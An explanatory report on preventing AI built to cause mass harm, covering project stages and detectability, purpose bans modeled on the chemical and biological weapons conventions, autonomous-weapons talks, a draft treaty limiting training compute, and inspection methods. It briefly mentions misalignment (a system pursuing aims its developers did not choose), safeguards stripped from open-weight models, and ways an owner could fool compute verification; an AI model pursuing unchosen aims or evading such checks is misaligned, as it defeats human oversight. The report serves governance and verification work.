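# Preventing AI built to cause mass harm, and why a secret project is hard to stop early

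## What AI built to cause mass harm means, and what a project to build it would need

Destructive AI is an AI system that its makers intend to cause mass harm. A government might want one as a weapon, and a terrorist group might want one to kill more people than it otherwise could. Governments trying to prevent this can use criminal law, controls over computer chips, and arms control (agreements between states to limit or give up certain weapons). All three face two difficulties. First, AI chips and most AI research are dual-use, meaning that they have both peaceful and harmful uses, so having them is little evidence of a plan to cause harm. Second, people who plan mass harm have good reason to run a covert project, a development effort whose existence or true purpose they hide from those who would stop it. A covert project may occupy a well-known building and officially do other work.

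### Harm by design, and harm that nobody designed

Destructive AI is AI that its developers design to cause mass harm. AI can also do great damage without being designed for it. Developers may make a mistake, so that software running a power network fails when people most need it. A customer may misuse an ordinary product, for example by asking a general chatbot about explosives. Researchers also worry about misalignment, in which a system picks up aims during training that its developers did not choose, and then pursues them.

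Much safety work assumes that the developer wants a safe product and needs help finding its faults. Prevention cannot rely on this assumption when a group wants to cause mass harm, because the group could run the same safety tests and treat an alarming result as progress.

Surveys of AI risk often put harm by design and misuse under one heading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which puts a purpose-built weapon in the same group as a misused chatbot. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) used an even broader category, which included any practice "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society". It looked about five years ahead, and many of its scenarios, such as tailored phishing emails and explosives on delivery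 drones, repurpose technology built for innocent reasons.

Destructive AI has no sharp boundary with either misuse or military AI. Someone who retrains a published model for mass killing has gone from misusing AI to building destructive AI, even though other people did most of the engineering for legitimate purposes. Most military AI falls well short of mass harm, but there is no agreed threshold at which a more effective weapon becomes a destructive AI system.

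### Two early papers on malevolent design

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, sorted dangerous systems into eight categories by cause and timing. The cause can be a deliberate act, a mistake, the system's surroundings or the system's own development, and the danger can enter before or after deployment. Deliberate acts include writing malicious software before deployment and hacking a harmless system to corrupt it afterwards. A cosmic ray that flips a bit in a running machine is an environmental cause. A system that improves itself until it no longer follows its rules has become dangerous through its own development.

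Yampolskiy thought deliberate design was the hardest danger to defend against, because a malicious designer can include every other kind of fault on purpose. That argument is about how bad such a system could be. Yampolskiy did not estimate how likely anyone is to build one. Another point in the paper still holds. Some people may want an AI system's harmful effects and design for them, so it isn't enough to reply, as sceptics of AI risk often do, that those effects depend on how engineers build the system and may never appear.

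*Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) lists who might build harmful AI, including militaries, governments, corporations, would-be world rulers, malicious hackers, doomsday cults, suicidal individuals, psychopaths seeking fame and criminals who want software to take the blame. It also includes people who deny that AI is risky and safety researchers who need a problem to justify their funding. Several of these groups do not want mass harm. The list covers motives but not the means to act on them, so it puts suicidal individuals alongside militaries.

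The same paper names two conditions that favour such a project: no qualified experts oversee the work, and its makers keep it secret. Pistono and Yampolskiy argued this largely by analogy with computer security, where closed software can hide flaws and tampering. They also conceded that open code is dangerous because it lets people with little skill turn a safe system into a harmful one. They made this point only in passing in 2016, but companies now publish powerful models for anyone to download, and modifying one is the cheapest way for a small group to build a harmful system.

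### Compute, algorithms, data and people

The core of a modern AI system is a model, which consists largely of a huge set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and inference is running the trained model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes three inputs to AI. Data is the raw material. Algorithms, which include the model's design and the training method, turn data into abilities. Compute is the computing power used to develop or run AI, and most of it comes from specialised chips. Skilled people have to assemble all three.

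Compute is the easiest of the four to measure. Analysts measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though newer models may have used more. Because chips differ in computing power, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

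An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that developers get between 15 and 35 percent of peak speed during the main phase of training. At 25 percent, a run the size of Grok 4's would take 100,000 H100s nearly eight months, and would take eight H100s about 8,000 years.

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the best place for governments to intervene. Large clusters of chips are detectable, sellers can refuse to supply them, and a few companies dominate key steps of their production. Data, algorithms and finished models are files that people can copy and send at almost no cost.

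The argument holds best for the largest general-purpose models, and a destructive project might not need one. Sastry and colleagues warn that small specialised models could also pose major risks. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but reflected this concern by setting the threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that better algorithms may greatly reduce the compute that dangerous AI requires, so any fixed threshold becomes less effective over time.

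Skilled researchers are scarcer than code but harder to count than chips. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of how many researchers matter to frontier AI, meaning AI at or near the best that exists. Estimates range from thousands to tens of millions, depending on who is included. Scher also expects AI systems to take over much of this research within several years. A project that used AI systems as researchers would need to recruit fewer people, so there would be fewer who might reveal it.

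### From the decision to the use

An early halt means stopping a project before it has a working system, when stopping still prevents the harm. As the project progresses, both what outsiders can see and how much a halt can still achieve change.

When a group first decides to build an AI to cause mass harm, there is almost nothing to observe. A few people have agreed on an aim, and perhaps someone has set aside a budget. An insider might report the plan, or an intelligence service might overhear it. Stopping the project at this stage would prevent everything that follows, but the only evidence would be of intent, and far more people talk about building something terrible than are able to do it.

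Recruitment and purchasing leave records, such as job offers, chip orders, requests for electricity and contracts with cloud companies. Renting compute leaves records too, and it is normal even at the top of the industry. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. A drug-discovery company's records would look the same. Stopping a project at this point prevents it from having a system, but the people and money remain available for another attempt elsewhere.

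Experiments come next, and many are tiny. Scher reports that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or roughly 10²¹ FLOP. On the assumptions above, eight H100s finish that much computation in about six days, so an outsider has little chance of noticing. But ideas that succeed in small tests often fail in large ones, so a team that wants to advance the frontier must eventually test at a scale that is easier to detect.

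Spending follows a similar pattern. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on compute for research and development with the cost of the final training runs that produced their released models. The final runs accounted for about 10 percent of that spending at OpenAI, 12 percent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23 percent at its rival MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, data generation and unreleased models. An observer who waits for the final run therefore misses most of the work. Stopping a project during the experiments still prevents the system from being built, but the researchers keep what they learned in their notes and memories. A latecomer may also skip much of this stage by copying what leading companies have shown to work, though the figures from these three companies are only weak evidence of how much that saves.

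Large-scale training is the easiest stage to notice, because thousands of chips must run together in a building that uses a lot of power. Scher calls chips and data centers the only input with a notable physical footprint. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that hiding a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult but cannot be ruled out. Even if observers found the building, they could not tell from it what the project was for. Stopping a training run partway prevents the system from being finished, unless someone has already taken a usable interim version.

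A project can also avoid this stage by starting from an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, and fine-tuning it with a short round of further training. Fine-tuning usually needs far less compute than the original training. In that case, the stage most visible to outsiders happened years earlier, in public, at a company with no harmful aim.

Once the makers begin using the system, the first clear sign of it may be the damage, so a halt at this stage can reduce the harm but can no longer reliably prevent it. Cutting off compute could still limit the scale, because running a model for many tasks at once takes a lot of chips. But the weights are a file, and seizing one copy doesn't remove the others.

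### Two meanings of halting in secret

People use "halting in secret" to mean two different things. It can mean that outsiders stop a project its makers are hiding. This is hard because somebody must find the project, establish what it is for and convince others before it succeeds. It can also mean that someone stops a project without any public action, for example when a ministry withdraws the funds, a company cancels the work or a foreign service sabotages the machines. In that case the project itself may be well known. Stuxnet, the software that disrupted Iran's nuclear programme, was a secret action against a programme the world already knew about.

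A state can find a secret project and end it without announcing it. The builder's secrecy delays the halt. Keeping the halt itself secret may make it easier to carry out, since nobody has to back down in public, but other governments then can't check that the project really ended or that the suspicion was sound.

### Who could do it now

Companies have the greatest means to build destructive AI. By Epoch AI's median estimates, five leading American developers each used the equivalent of 0.6 to 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A government or a faction of insiders could use this capacity to build destructive AI, though nothing suggests that the companies themselves want to.

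States have the money and the motives that Pistono and Yampolskiy listed, but private companies own most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own 71 percent of the world's AI compute. Even "sovereign AI" projects, which governments promote in their national interest, appear to belong mostly to companies, according to Epoch AI. A state that wanted destructive AI would probably have to work through firms on its own territory or build up a stock of chips.

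A project to build AI for mass harm would not have to match the budgets of the leading AI companies. Denain and Wu put the cost of a year's research compute at $216 million for Z.ai and $141 million for MiniMax, in periods ending in 2025. By October 2026 Z.ai had the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks, six to seven months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The $216 million leaves out hardware that Z.ai owns, and the company's costs have very likely risen since. Still, many governments could afford sums of this order. Google reported in 2025 that government-backed groups and criminals had already begun to deploy malicious software with AI built in.

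Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that small groups use existing AI models instead of building their own. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that the monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism found that a cell aligned with Al Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that the jihadist group Boko Haram has adopted AI in its fighting and daily operations. Criminals who advertise their own model may not have one. Google found that Xanthorox, which its sellers present as independent, relied on commercial models whose safeguards had been bypassed. These are all misuses of ordinary products, and none required a project with the stages described above.

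Open-weight models bring small groups closer to building AI meant to cause mass harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers and users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. No one can recall a model after its release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial compute and expertise, which for now concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. But a capable team can strip a model's safeguards once and republish it, and ordinary users can then download the result. In 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months, by Epoch AI's measure.

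### Where each option would act

Governments can act against destructive AI in six broad ways. Some depend on verification, the methods one party uses to check that another is keeping an agreement.

| Option | What it acts on | Stage it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful purposes | The aim of the project, whatever technology it uses | Decision; recruitment |
| Verified limit on AI development | Large chip clusters and advanced research, whatever their aim | Experiments; large-scale training |
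| Denial of means to dangerous actors | Chips, cloud services and model weights | Purchasing; large-scale training |
| Oversight within each country | Companies, laboratories and their staff | Recruitment through large-scale training |
| Threats, sabotage and force | A government's willingness to proceed, or its facilities | Decision; large-scale training |
| Defences | The people and systems an attack would hit | Use |

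## The case for banning harmful purposes

A government can ban building AI for mass harm while keeping chips, models and research legal. The main attraction of such a ban is that it burdens honest developers very little. A limit on chips or training runs restricts drug companies as well as weapons makers, so every industry that uses AI has a reason to resist it. A ban on harmful purposes would probably meet less resistance, because few people will publicly defend a right to build AI that kills large numbers of civilians.

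A ban on purposes also covers projects that fall below any compute threshold, such as a small specialised model or a fine-tuned open-weight one, and nobody has to revise it when algorithms improve. It can apply early in a project, too. Many countries' conspiracy laws already let prosecutors charge people who have agreed to commit murder and taken a first step towards it. A similar offence for destructive AI would let police act on an informant's report before a group had bought any chips.

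### How the general purpose criterion works

The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, opened in 1993, already ban weapons by purpose. Both use a general purpose criterion, a rule that bans anything held for hostile purposes instead of listing banned items.

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective purposes. It separately forbids weapons and equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. A vaccine maker may therefore keep anthrax, but a government that grows tonnes of it without a peaceful reason breaches the convention even if it has never built a bomb.

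The chemical convention instead treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and holds types and amounts that fit that purpose. Water companies can therefore lawfully buy chlorine by the tonne. International investigators later concluded that Syrian helicopters had dropped cylinders of chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, and under the convention that chlorine was a chemical weapon.

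Because the rule doesn't name substances, it also covers new ones. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. Novichok agents weren't on any of the chemical convention's lists at the time, but using one as a weapon still breached the treaty. States added Novichok agents to the lists the following year, which changed what members had to declare to inspectors but not what the treaty allowed.

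The drawback of banning purposes is that an accuser has to prove intent. The drafters made this easier by referring to types and quantities, so that an accuser can compare what a state holds with what it says the material is for. If the two don't match, the state has to explain why. The main practical doubt about extending the criterion to AI is whether anyone could make a similar comparison for an AI system.

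### Inspectors for one treaty and none for the other

The two conventions share a criterion but have very different institutions. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, in The Hague, implements the chemical one. Members must declare their chemical weapons and industrial plants that handle listed chemicals, and the organisation's inspectors check these declarations on site. The inspectors also oversaw the destruction of every declared stockpile. The United States was the last to finish destroying its stockpile, in 2023. Any member can request a short-notice inspection of any site, called a challenge inspection, but none has ever done so.

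The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection body. Members are supposed to send each other yearly reports on their laboratories and on unusual outbreaks of disease, but many never do. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Governments negotiated for years over an inspection system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The treaty had already failed to stop the Soviet Union, which signed it and then hid a weapons programme behind civilian biotechnology, as Davis (1999) recounts in *Nuclear Blindness*.

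A treaty on AI could copy the chemical convention's two layers. One layer would ban AI intended for mass harm, in terms general enough to need no updating. The other would list things that owners must declare, such as large chip clusters, and states could revise the list as technology changed. A treaty with only the first layer would be much easier to negotiate, but it would leave states with little information about compliance, as the biological convention does.

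### What the conventions already cover

Neither convention mentions AI, but both forbid members to develop the weapons in question. The clearest case is a government that trains a model to design a nerve agent for war, which breaks the chemical convention on any ordinary reading, just as hiring chemists to do it would. The chemical convention also forbids members to help anyone else do such work, and both conventions oblige members to enforce the ban within their own territory. A 2004 Security Council resolution requires every state, including those outside the conventions, to outlaw attempts by private groups to develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

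The law is less clear when a team has trained a model but made nothing with it. The conventions cover germs, chemicals and the equipment designed to use them as weapons, and a model's weights are none of these. An accuser would have to argue that training the model was part of developing a weapon. That argument looks sound if the team's records show a hostile aim, but weak if the only evidence is that the model is good at chemistry.

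The conventions also leave out AI that would kill by other means, for example by disabling power and water systems or directing large numbers of armed drones. International humanitarian law forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, but it mostly governs how armies fight rather than what governments may build beforehand. Ordinary criminal law covers private plotters everywhere but is little use against a government running the project itself.

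### The talks on autonomous weapons

The closest thing to a treaty on AI weapons is a long negotiation in Geneva about lethal autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 members have used it to restrict arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of an agreement, but did not decide whether it would be binding. The group adopted its text on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

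The text defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target with deadly results and without a human operator stepping in. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the rest at a preparatory meeting a week later, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said that humanitarian law applies to these weapons, and that people must exercise control and judgment to keep their use lawful. He also said that states should reduce risks throughout a weapon's life and make sure someone is accountable.

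An earlier draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), shows that such rules can closely resemble the older conventions. It would have barred states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, but allowed them to keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures. Like the general purpose criterion, that exception depends on why a state holds the weapons and how many it holds. The experts changed the draft considerably before September. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, and that important paragraphs had been removed.

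The definition doesn't clearly limit what counts as part of a weapon. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, Aurel Sari points out that earlier drafts covered only components with a functional link to the weapon, while the agreed wording covers anything "operating together" with it. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a separate program may confirm it and any of several weapons may fire, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. Since the definition depends on what a system can do, Sari argues, states might have to treat ordinary sensors and software as parts of a weapon because they could feed into an attack. A definition based on capability therefore begins to cover dual-use equipment, a problem that a ban on purposes would avoid.

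Governments disagree more about whether to make the rules binding than about the text. Russia told the September meeting that existing law is enough and that states should choose for themselves how to keep weapons under human control. The United States praised the text but asked for more work on how existing law applies. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said the words on human judgment set no new legal standard and should not lead to a binding agreement. India did not want rules to hold back legitimate research. China supported further rules within the convention and a new mandate that everyone could accept, but did not ask for a treaty. Campaign funders quoted in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) named the United States, Russia, India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations.

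A large and growing group of states takes the other side. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number was over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In November 2026 the campaign Stop Killer Robots, using a looser test, counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push.

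At the convention's review conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, opposition from the United States, Russia and others prevented formal treaty negotiations, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The members instead told the experts to draft an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and postponed choosing between a binding protocol and a voluntary framework until the drafting is done. The Swiss foreign ministry called this "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

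Even if the September text were binding, it would do only part of what a ban on destructive AI needs to do. It leaves many autonomous weapons legal as long as armies use them lawfully, and it concerns weapons that engage targets, so it would not cover a model that designs a pathogen. The talks are more useful as evidence of what governments will accept. Governments took more than ten years to agree on a definition and some non-binding principles, and several leading military powers still oppose a treaty or have not asked for one.

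### Human control of nuclear weapons

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, the United States and China jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022.

The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons. It doesn't limit how much AI either country may put into the systems that detect an incoming attack or advise a president, although a false warning from such a system could shape the decision. It also includes no way to check compliance. The leaders could probably agree because neither gave up anything their government openly wanted. Still, two rivals publicly called a particular role for AI unacceptable without settling any of the arguments about chips or inspections.

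### What a ban can do without inspectors

Supporters of purpose bans can reasonably answer that a law may be worth having even if nobody can verify compliance. Almost every state now treats chemical weapons as shameful, and governments accused of using them usually deny it. A clear ban on destructive AI would give researchers a legal reason to refuse the work and to report colleagues who accept it. Suppliers would have grounds to cancel contracts, and prosecutors would have a charge to bring once someone talked. India warned in September against stigmatising emerging technologies, but a ban on purposes would stigmatise only plans for mass harm.

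Stigma works best on those who care about their reputation or need many willing helpers, which includes most companies and governments but not a doomsday cult. A state that can keep its programme secret may also avoid the shame. The Soviet breach suggests that a government can sign a ban, approve of it in public and ignore it for years. A norm is therefore better at discouraging open programmes and eventual use than at stopping secret development, which an early halt requires.

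Verification would be hard to add later, because the same model can serve a permitted and a forbidden purpose. A drug company can use a model that predicts which compounds are poisonous to discard them, and a weapons maker could use it to choose them. The test of types and quantities also doesn't work for models. Ten tonnes of a toxin need explaining in a way that ten grams may not, but the number of copies of a model doesn't show what it is for. Even the removal of a model's safeguards is only weak evidence of a forbidden purpose, because it is so common.

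Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, examined the narrower problem of how inspectors could tell whether AI controls a particular function of a military machine, such as a drone's decision to fire. This is difficult because even engineers may not be able to interpret the software, AI leaves no visible mark on the machine, and armies will not show outsiders their code. Mittelsteadt proposes that the owner need open only the firing system to inspectors, who then trace where it gets its orders. If orders can come from a part the owner has kept closed, the inspectors must assume that AI could be giving those orders.

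Software can also change after an inspection. Mittelsteadt proposes recording a cryptographic hash of the approved code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program, which inspectors could check on a later visit. But armies constantly update software for good reasons, so a changed fingerprint would often mean only that the inspectors have to start again. The experts in Geneva have not solved this problem either. France and the United States both listed the legal review of modified weapons among the unfinished subjects in the September text.

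Mittelsteadt presents these methods as starting points that engineers still need to test, and political obstacles may block them before technical ones do. In the Oxford University report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) deliberately made pessimistic assumptions about verification and still judged several kinds of AI agreement workable. Detailed rules for mobile AI devices in weapons were an exception, because they face "severe political challenges". For example, an army that let foreign inspectors study its drones' software would show them how to defeat the drones.

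A ban on harmful purposes depends on what a model's developers intend, but even a perfect inspection of the finished model would show only what it can do. The best evidence of intent is in the project's own records: the data the developers chose, the results they counted as success, and what they told their funders. An outside inspector will usually need an insider or a court order to get these records.

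## The case for a verified limit on AI development

Governments could avoid having to prove intent by limiting how powerful an AI system anyone may build, whatever it is for. Inspectors would check quantities such as how many chips a site has and how long they ran. A state that exceeded the limit would be in breach whether it was building a weapon or a medical tool. Supporters accept restricting honest developers because nobody can reliably verify what a system is for.

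Most people who propose such a limit worry more about misalignment than about destructive AI. They want to postpone superintelligence, AI that far surpasses the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks, until researchers know how to control it. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that a halt would also reduce misuse and geopolitical instability, so people who doubt that AI will escape control might support it too. The limit would also apply to any government that wanted to build a weapon at the frontier of AI.

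### A draft treaty to halt the most capable AI

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Their draft treaty would create an executive council with the United States and China as its first members, each with a veto. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections. Other states would have a strong reason to join, because members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders.

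The draft presumes intent by treating any development that breaks the training limits without permission as an attempt to build superintelligence. An accuser would therefore have to show only that a training run was too large, whereas the general purpose criterion requires an accuser to show what the material was for.

Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site, meaning a data center or laboratory whose owner has reported it to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. A register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the equipment that connects them. Countries would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved chips. Broken chips would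 count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so nobody could keep working chips by reporting them as scrap. Companies would still own their chips, though those with small clusters might have to house them in a larger data center and use them remotely.

Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to a declared site. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because so few companies are involved. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them.

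The draft sets these limits on training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with all code and data; approval by American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, with possible exemptions for safe uses |
| Further training of models older than the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban, with the same possible exemptions |

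Sixteen H100s running efficiently would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore run small experiments, but a forbidden run would be impractically slow. Many models that people already use took more computation to train than the limit allows. DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, took about three times the limit, and Grok 4 about 500 times. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low because nobody knows how large a run would produce a dangerous system.

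They also expect algorithms to improve, and use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, abilities that took 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty began would take 10²² a little over four years later, and nobody would have to report the run. The draft therefore also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered sites, and more efficient chips, but not research on applications such as medical diagnosis. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and station auditors in companies that used to do the forbidden research. They would also allow only listed techniques in monitored training runs, so an unfamiliar technique would be a sign that someone had broken the rules.

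The research rules are the least developed part of the draft. In a reply to critics, MIRI conceded that it does not yet have a good definition of restricted research. About two-thirds of recent innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide, so chip controls alone would block only about a third of them. MIRI is somewhat reassured that much of the progress in algorithms depends on few people, and guesses that it would fall to about a third of its current rate if the top 500 researchers stopped. That estimate assumes people still do most of the research, and MIRI expects verification to be harder once AI systems do it. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI development could soon involve little or no human work (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

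A government accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order more monitoring, demand that the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft authorises members to sabotage or destroy the hardware. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but would have to surrender or disable its large clusters first.

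The draft also allows challenge inspections, with access within 24 hours and up to 20 a year in any one country. But the council has to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Both would still receive all of the technical body's data and could use national technical means (satellites, intercepts and other methods a state uses to watch another without its cooperation).

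### Plan A: slower development under joint control

MIRI's draft would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends slowing that progress instead. It describes this "Plan A" through an imagined history in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this deal but does not predict it.

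Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, explains the deal in three steps. First, the two governments would order chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and both would send auditors to check. Second, they would trace the chips already in use through sales records and the power demand of large data centers. By the plan's estimate, this would find 98.5 percent of existing chips. There is a separate dispute over how much a secret project could do with the rest. Third, the countries would move almost all chips, old and new, to licensed data centers where each side could audit the other.

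Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek would keep training and selling models in these data centers, up to a shared ceiling on capability. Both countries would raise the ceiling at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they would pause once AI systems were about as capable as the most brilliant people, and use those systems to work out how to make stronger ones safe. China might accept because it is behind, so enforced parity would improve its position.

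The plan keeps AI advancing partly because its supporters doubt that any such deal can last. Astral Codex Ten cites New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons until it expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. Better algorithms would also make dangerous training possible on ever fewer chips, until any computer as large as a university's could be used to violate the deal.

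Plan A would also make all AI research public. Tom Davidson explains in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that companies would have to publish new algorithms, and a joint consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. This openness helps rivals trust each other, but it is a serious weakness against destructive AI, because a group outside the agreement could read about the forbidden algorithms and use them on whatever chips it had. MIRI's draft is meant to stop researchers from discovering such algorithms at all.

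### How inspectors would check a declared site

Both plans rely on checking that the chips at a declared site do only what their owner reports. For example, a company might declare 10,000 H100s and report that it used them for a month to answer customers' questions.

Inspectors would start by counting the chips. They would compare the serial numbers in the building with the register, and the register with the manufacturers' sales records. Cameras and tamper-evident enclosures would then show whether anyone added or removed chips between visits.

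The company would also have to log every job, including the model, code and data it used. To prevent anyone from rewriting the log, the hardware would produce a cryptographic commitment for each job. This is a fingerprint like the one Mittelsteadt proposes for weapons software, and it reveals nothing about the data.

Next, inspectors would compare the log with the chips' actual use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this compute accounting. Power meters would show how hard the chips had worked, and devices on the network cables could record the data passing between them. If the logged jobs would occupy the chips for 20 days but the meters show 30 days of heavy use, the company would have to explain the other ten. Network traffic also helps distinguish training from ordinary use because, with the methods used in 2025, chips exchange far more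 data when they train a model than when they run one.

A log can add up and still be false, so inspectors would re-run some of the jobs in it. They would pick jobs at random, run the declared code and data on computers they trust, and compare the results with the originals. A modest sample catches widespread cheating. Suppose a re-run always exposes a false job. If 5 percent of the jobs in a log are false, a random sample of 100 will miss them all less than 1 percent of the time, but if only 1 percent are false, it will miss them all about 37 percent of the time. Re-runs are less reliable than this in practice. The same model can give slightly different outputs each time, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and Baker and colleagues warn that an owner might design code or data to pass a partial re-run.

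Once the inspectors trust the log, they can test whether the logged work was legal. They might check that a training run stayed below the limit, or that the finished model lacks a forbidden ability.

The company and its government will not want to show rivals the model itself. In *AI Verification: Infrastructure for Prosperity, Governance, and Peace* (2026), Ben Harack, who led the Oxford report on verification, suggests that the owner take the logged data to a neutral data center that both sides oversee. There, the commitments would prove that the data were the originals. Software that both sides had inspected would run the tests, and only the result would leave the building. The test questions could also stay secret, which matters because a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may contain dangerous information, and an owner who saw the test in advance could train the model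 to pass.

### What exists and what engineers still have to build

Some of these tools already work. Nvidia's recent chips support confidential computing, which keeps data private while the chip processes it. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have shown how several organisations can inspect the same code and then run it on data they keep secret from each other. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models. It is riskier for state secrets, because its designers did not build it to withstand attacks by the United States or China.

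Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Any one of them, if complete, could be enough to verify compliance, so a cheater would have to get past every layer that states had built.

| Layer | What it would do | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what each chip runs | Rivals need designs they both trust, and may have to replace insecure chips |
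| Network taps | Intercept data passing between chips | Engineers need suitable devices and a way to compare traffic with the log |
| Power meters and other sensors | Show how much computing took place | Engineers need better estimates of each job's power use, and tamper-proof enclosures |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report breaches safely | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
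| Interviews | Expose inconsistent accounts | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Gather evidence without the owner's help | Other states find it hard to check the evidence |

States could start using the last three fairly quickly, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. The others could give much stronger evidence, but for now a capable state could probably get around them.

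Harack and colleagues also conclude that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data center computing, but could probably do so after a few years of serious effort. States would have to install special verification hardware and build the neutral data center. Astral Codex Ten expects the technology for Plan A to take one or two years. Until methods improve, MIRI's draft would keep inspectors on site and require owners to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not confirm.

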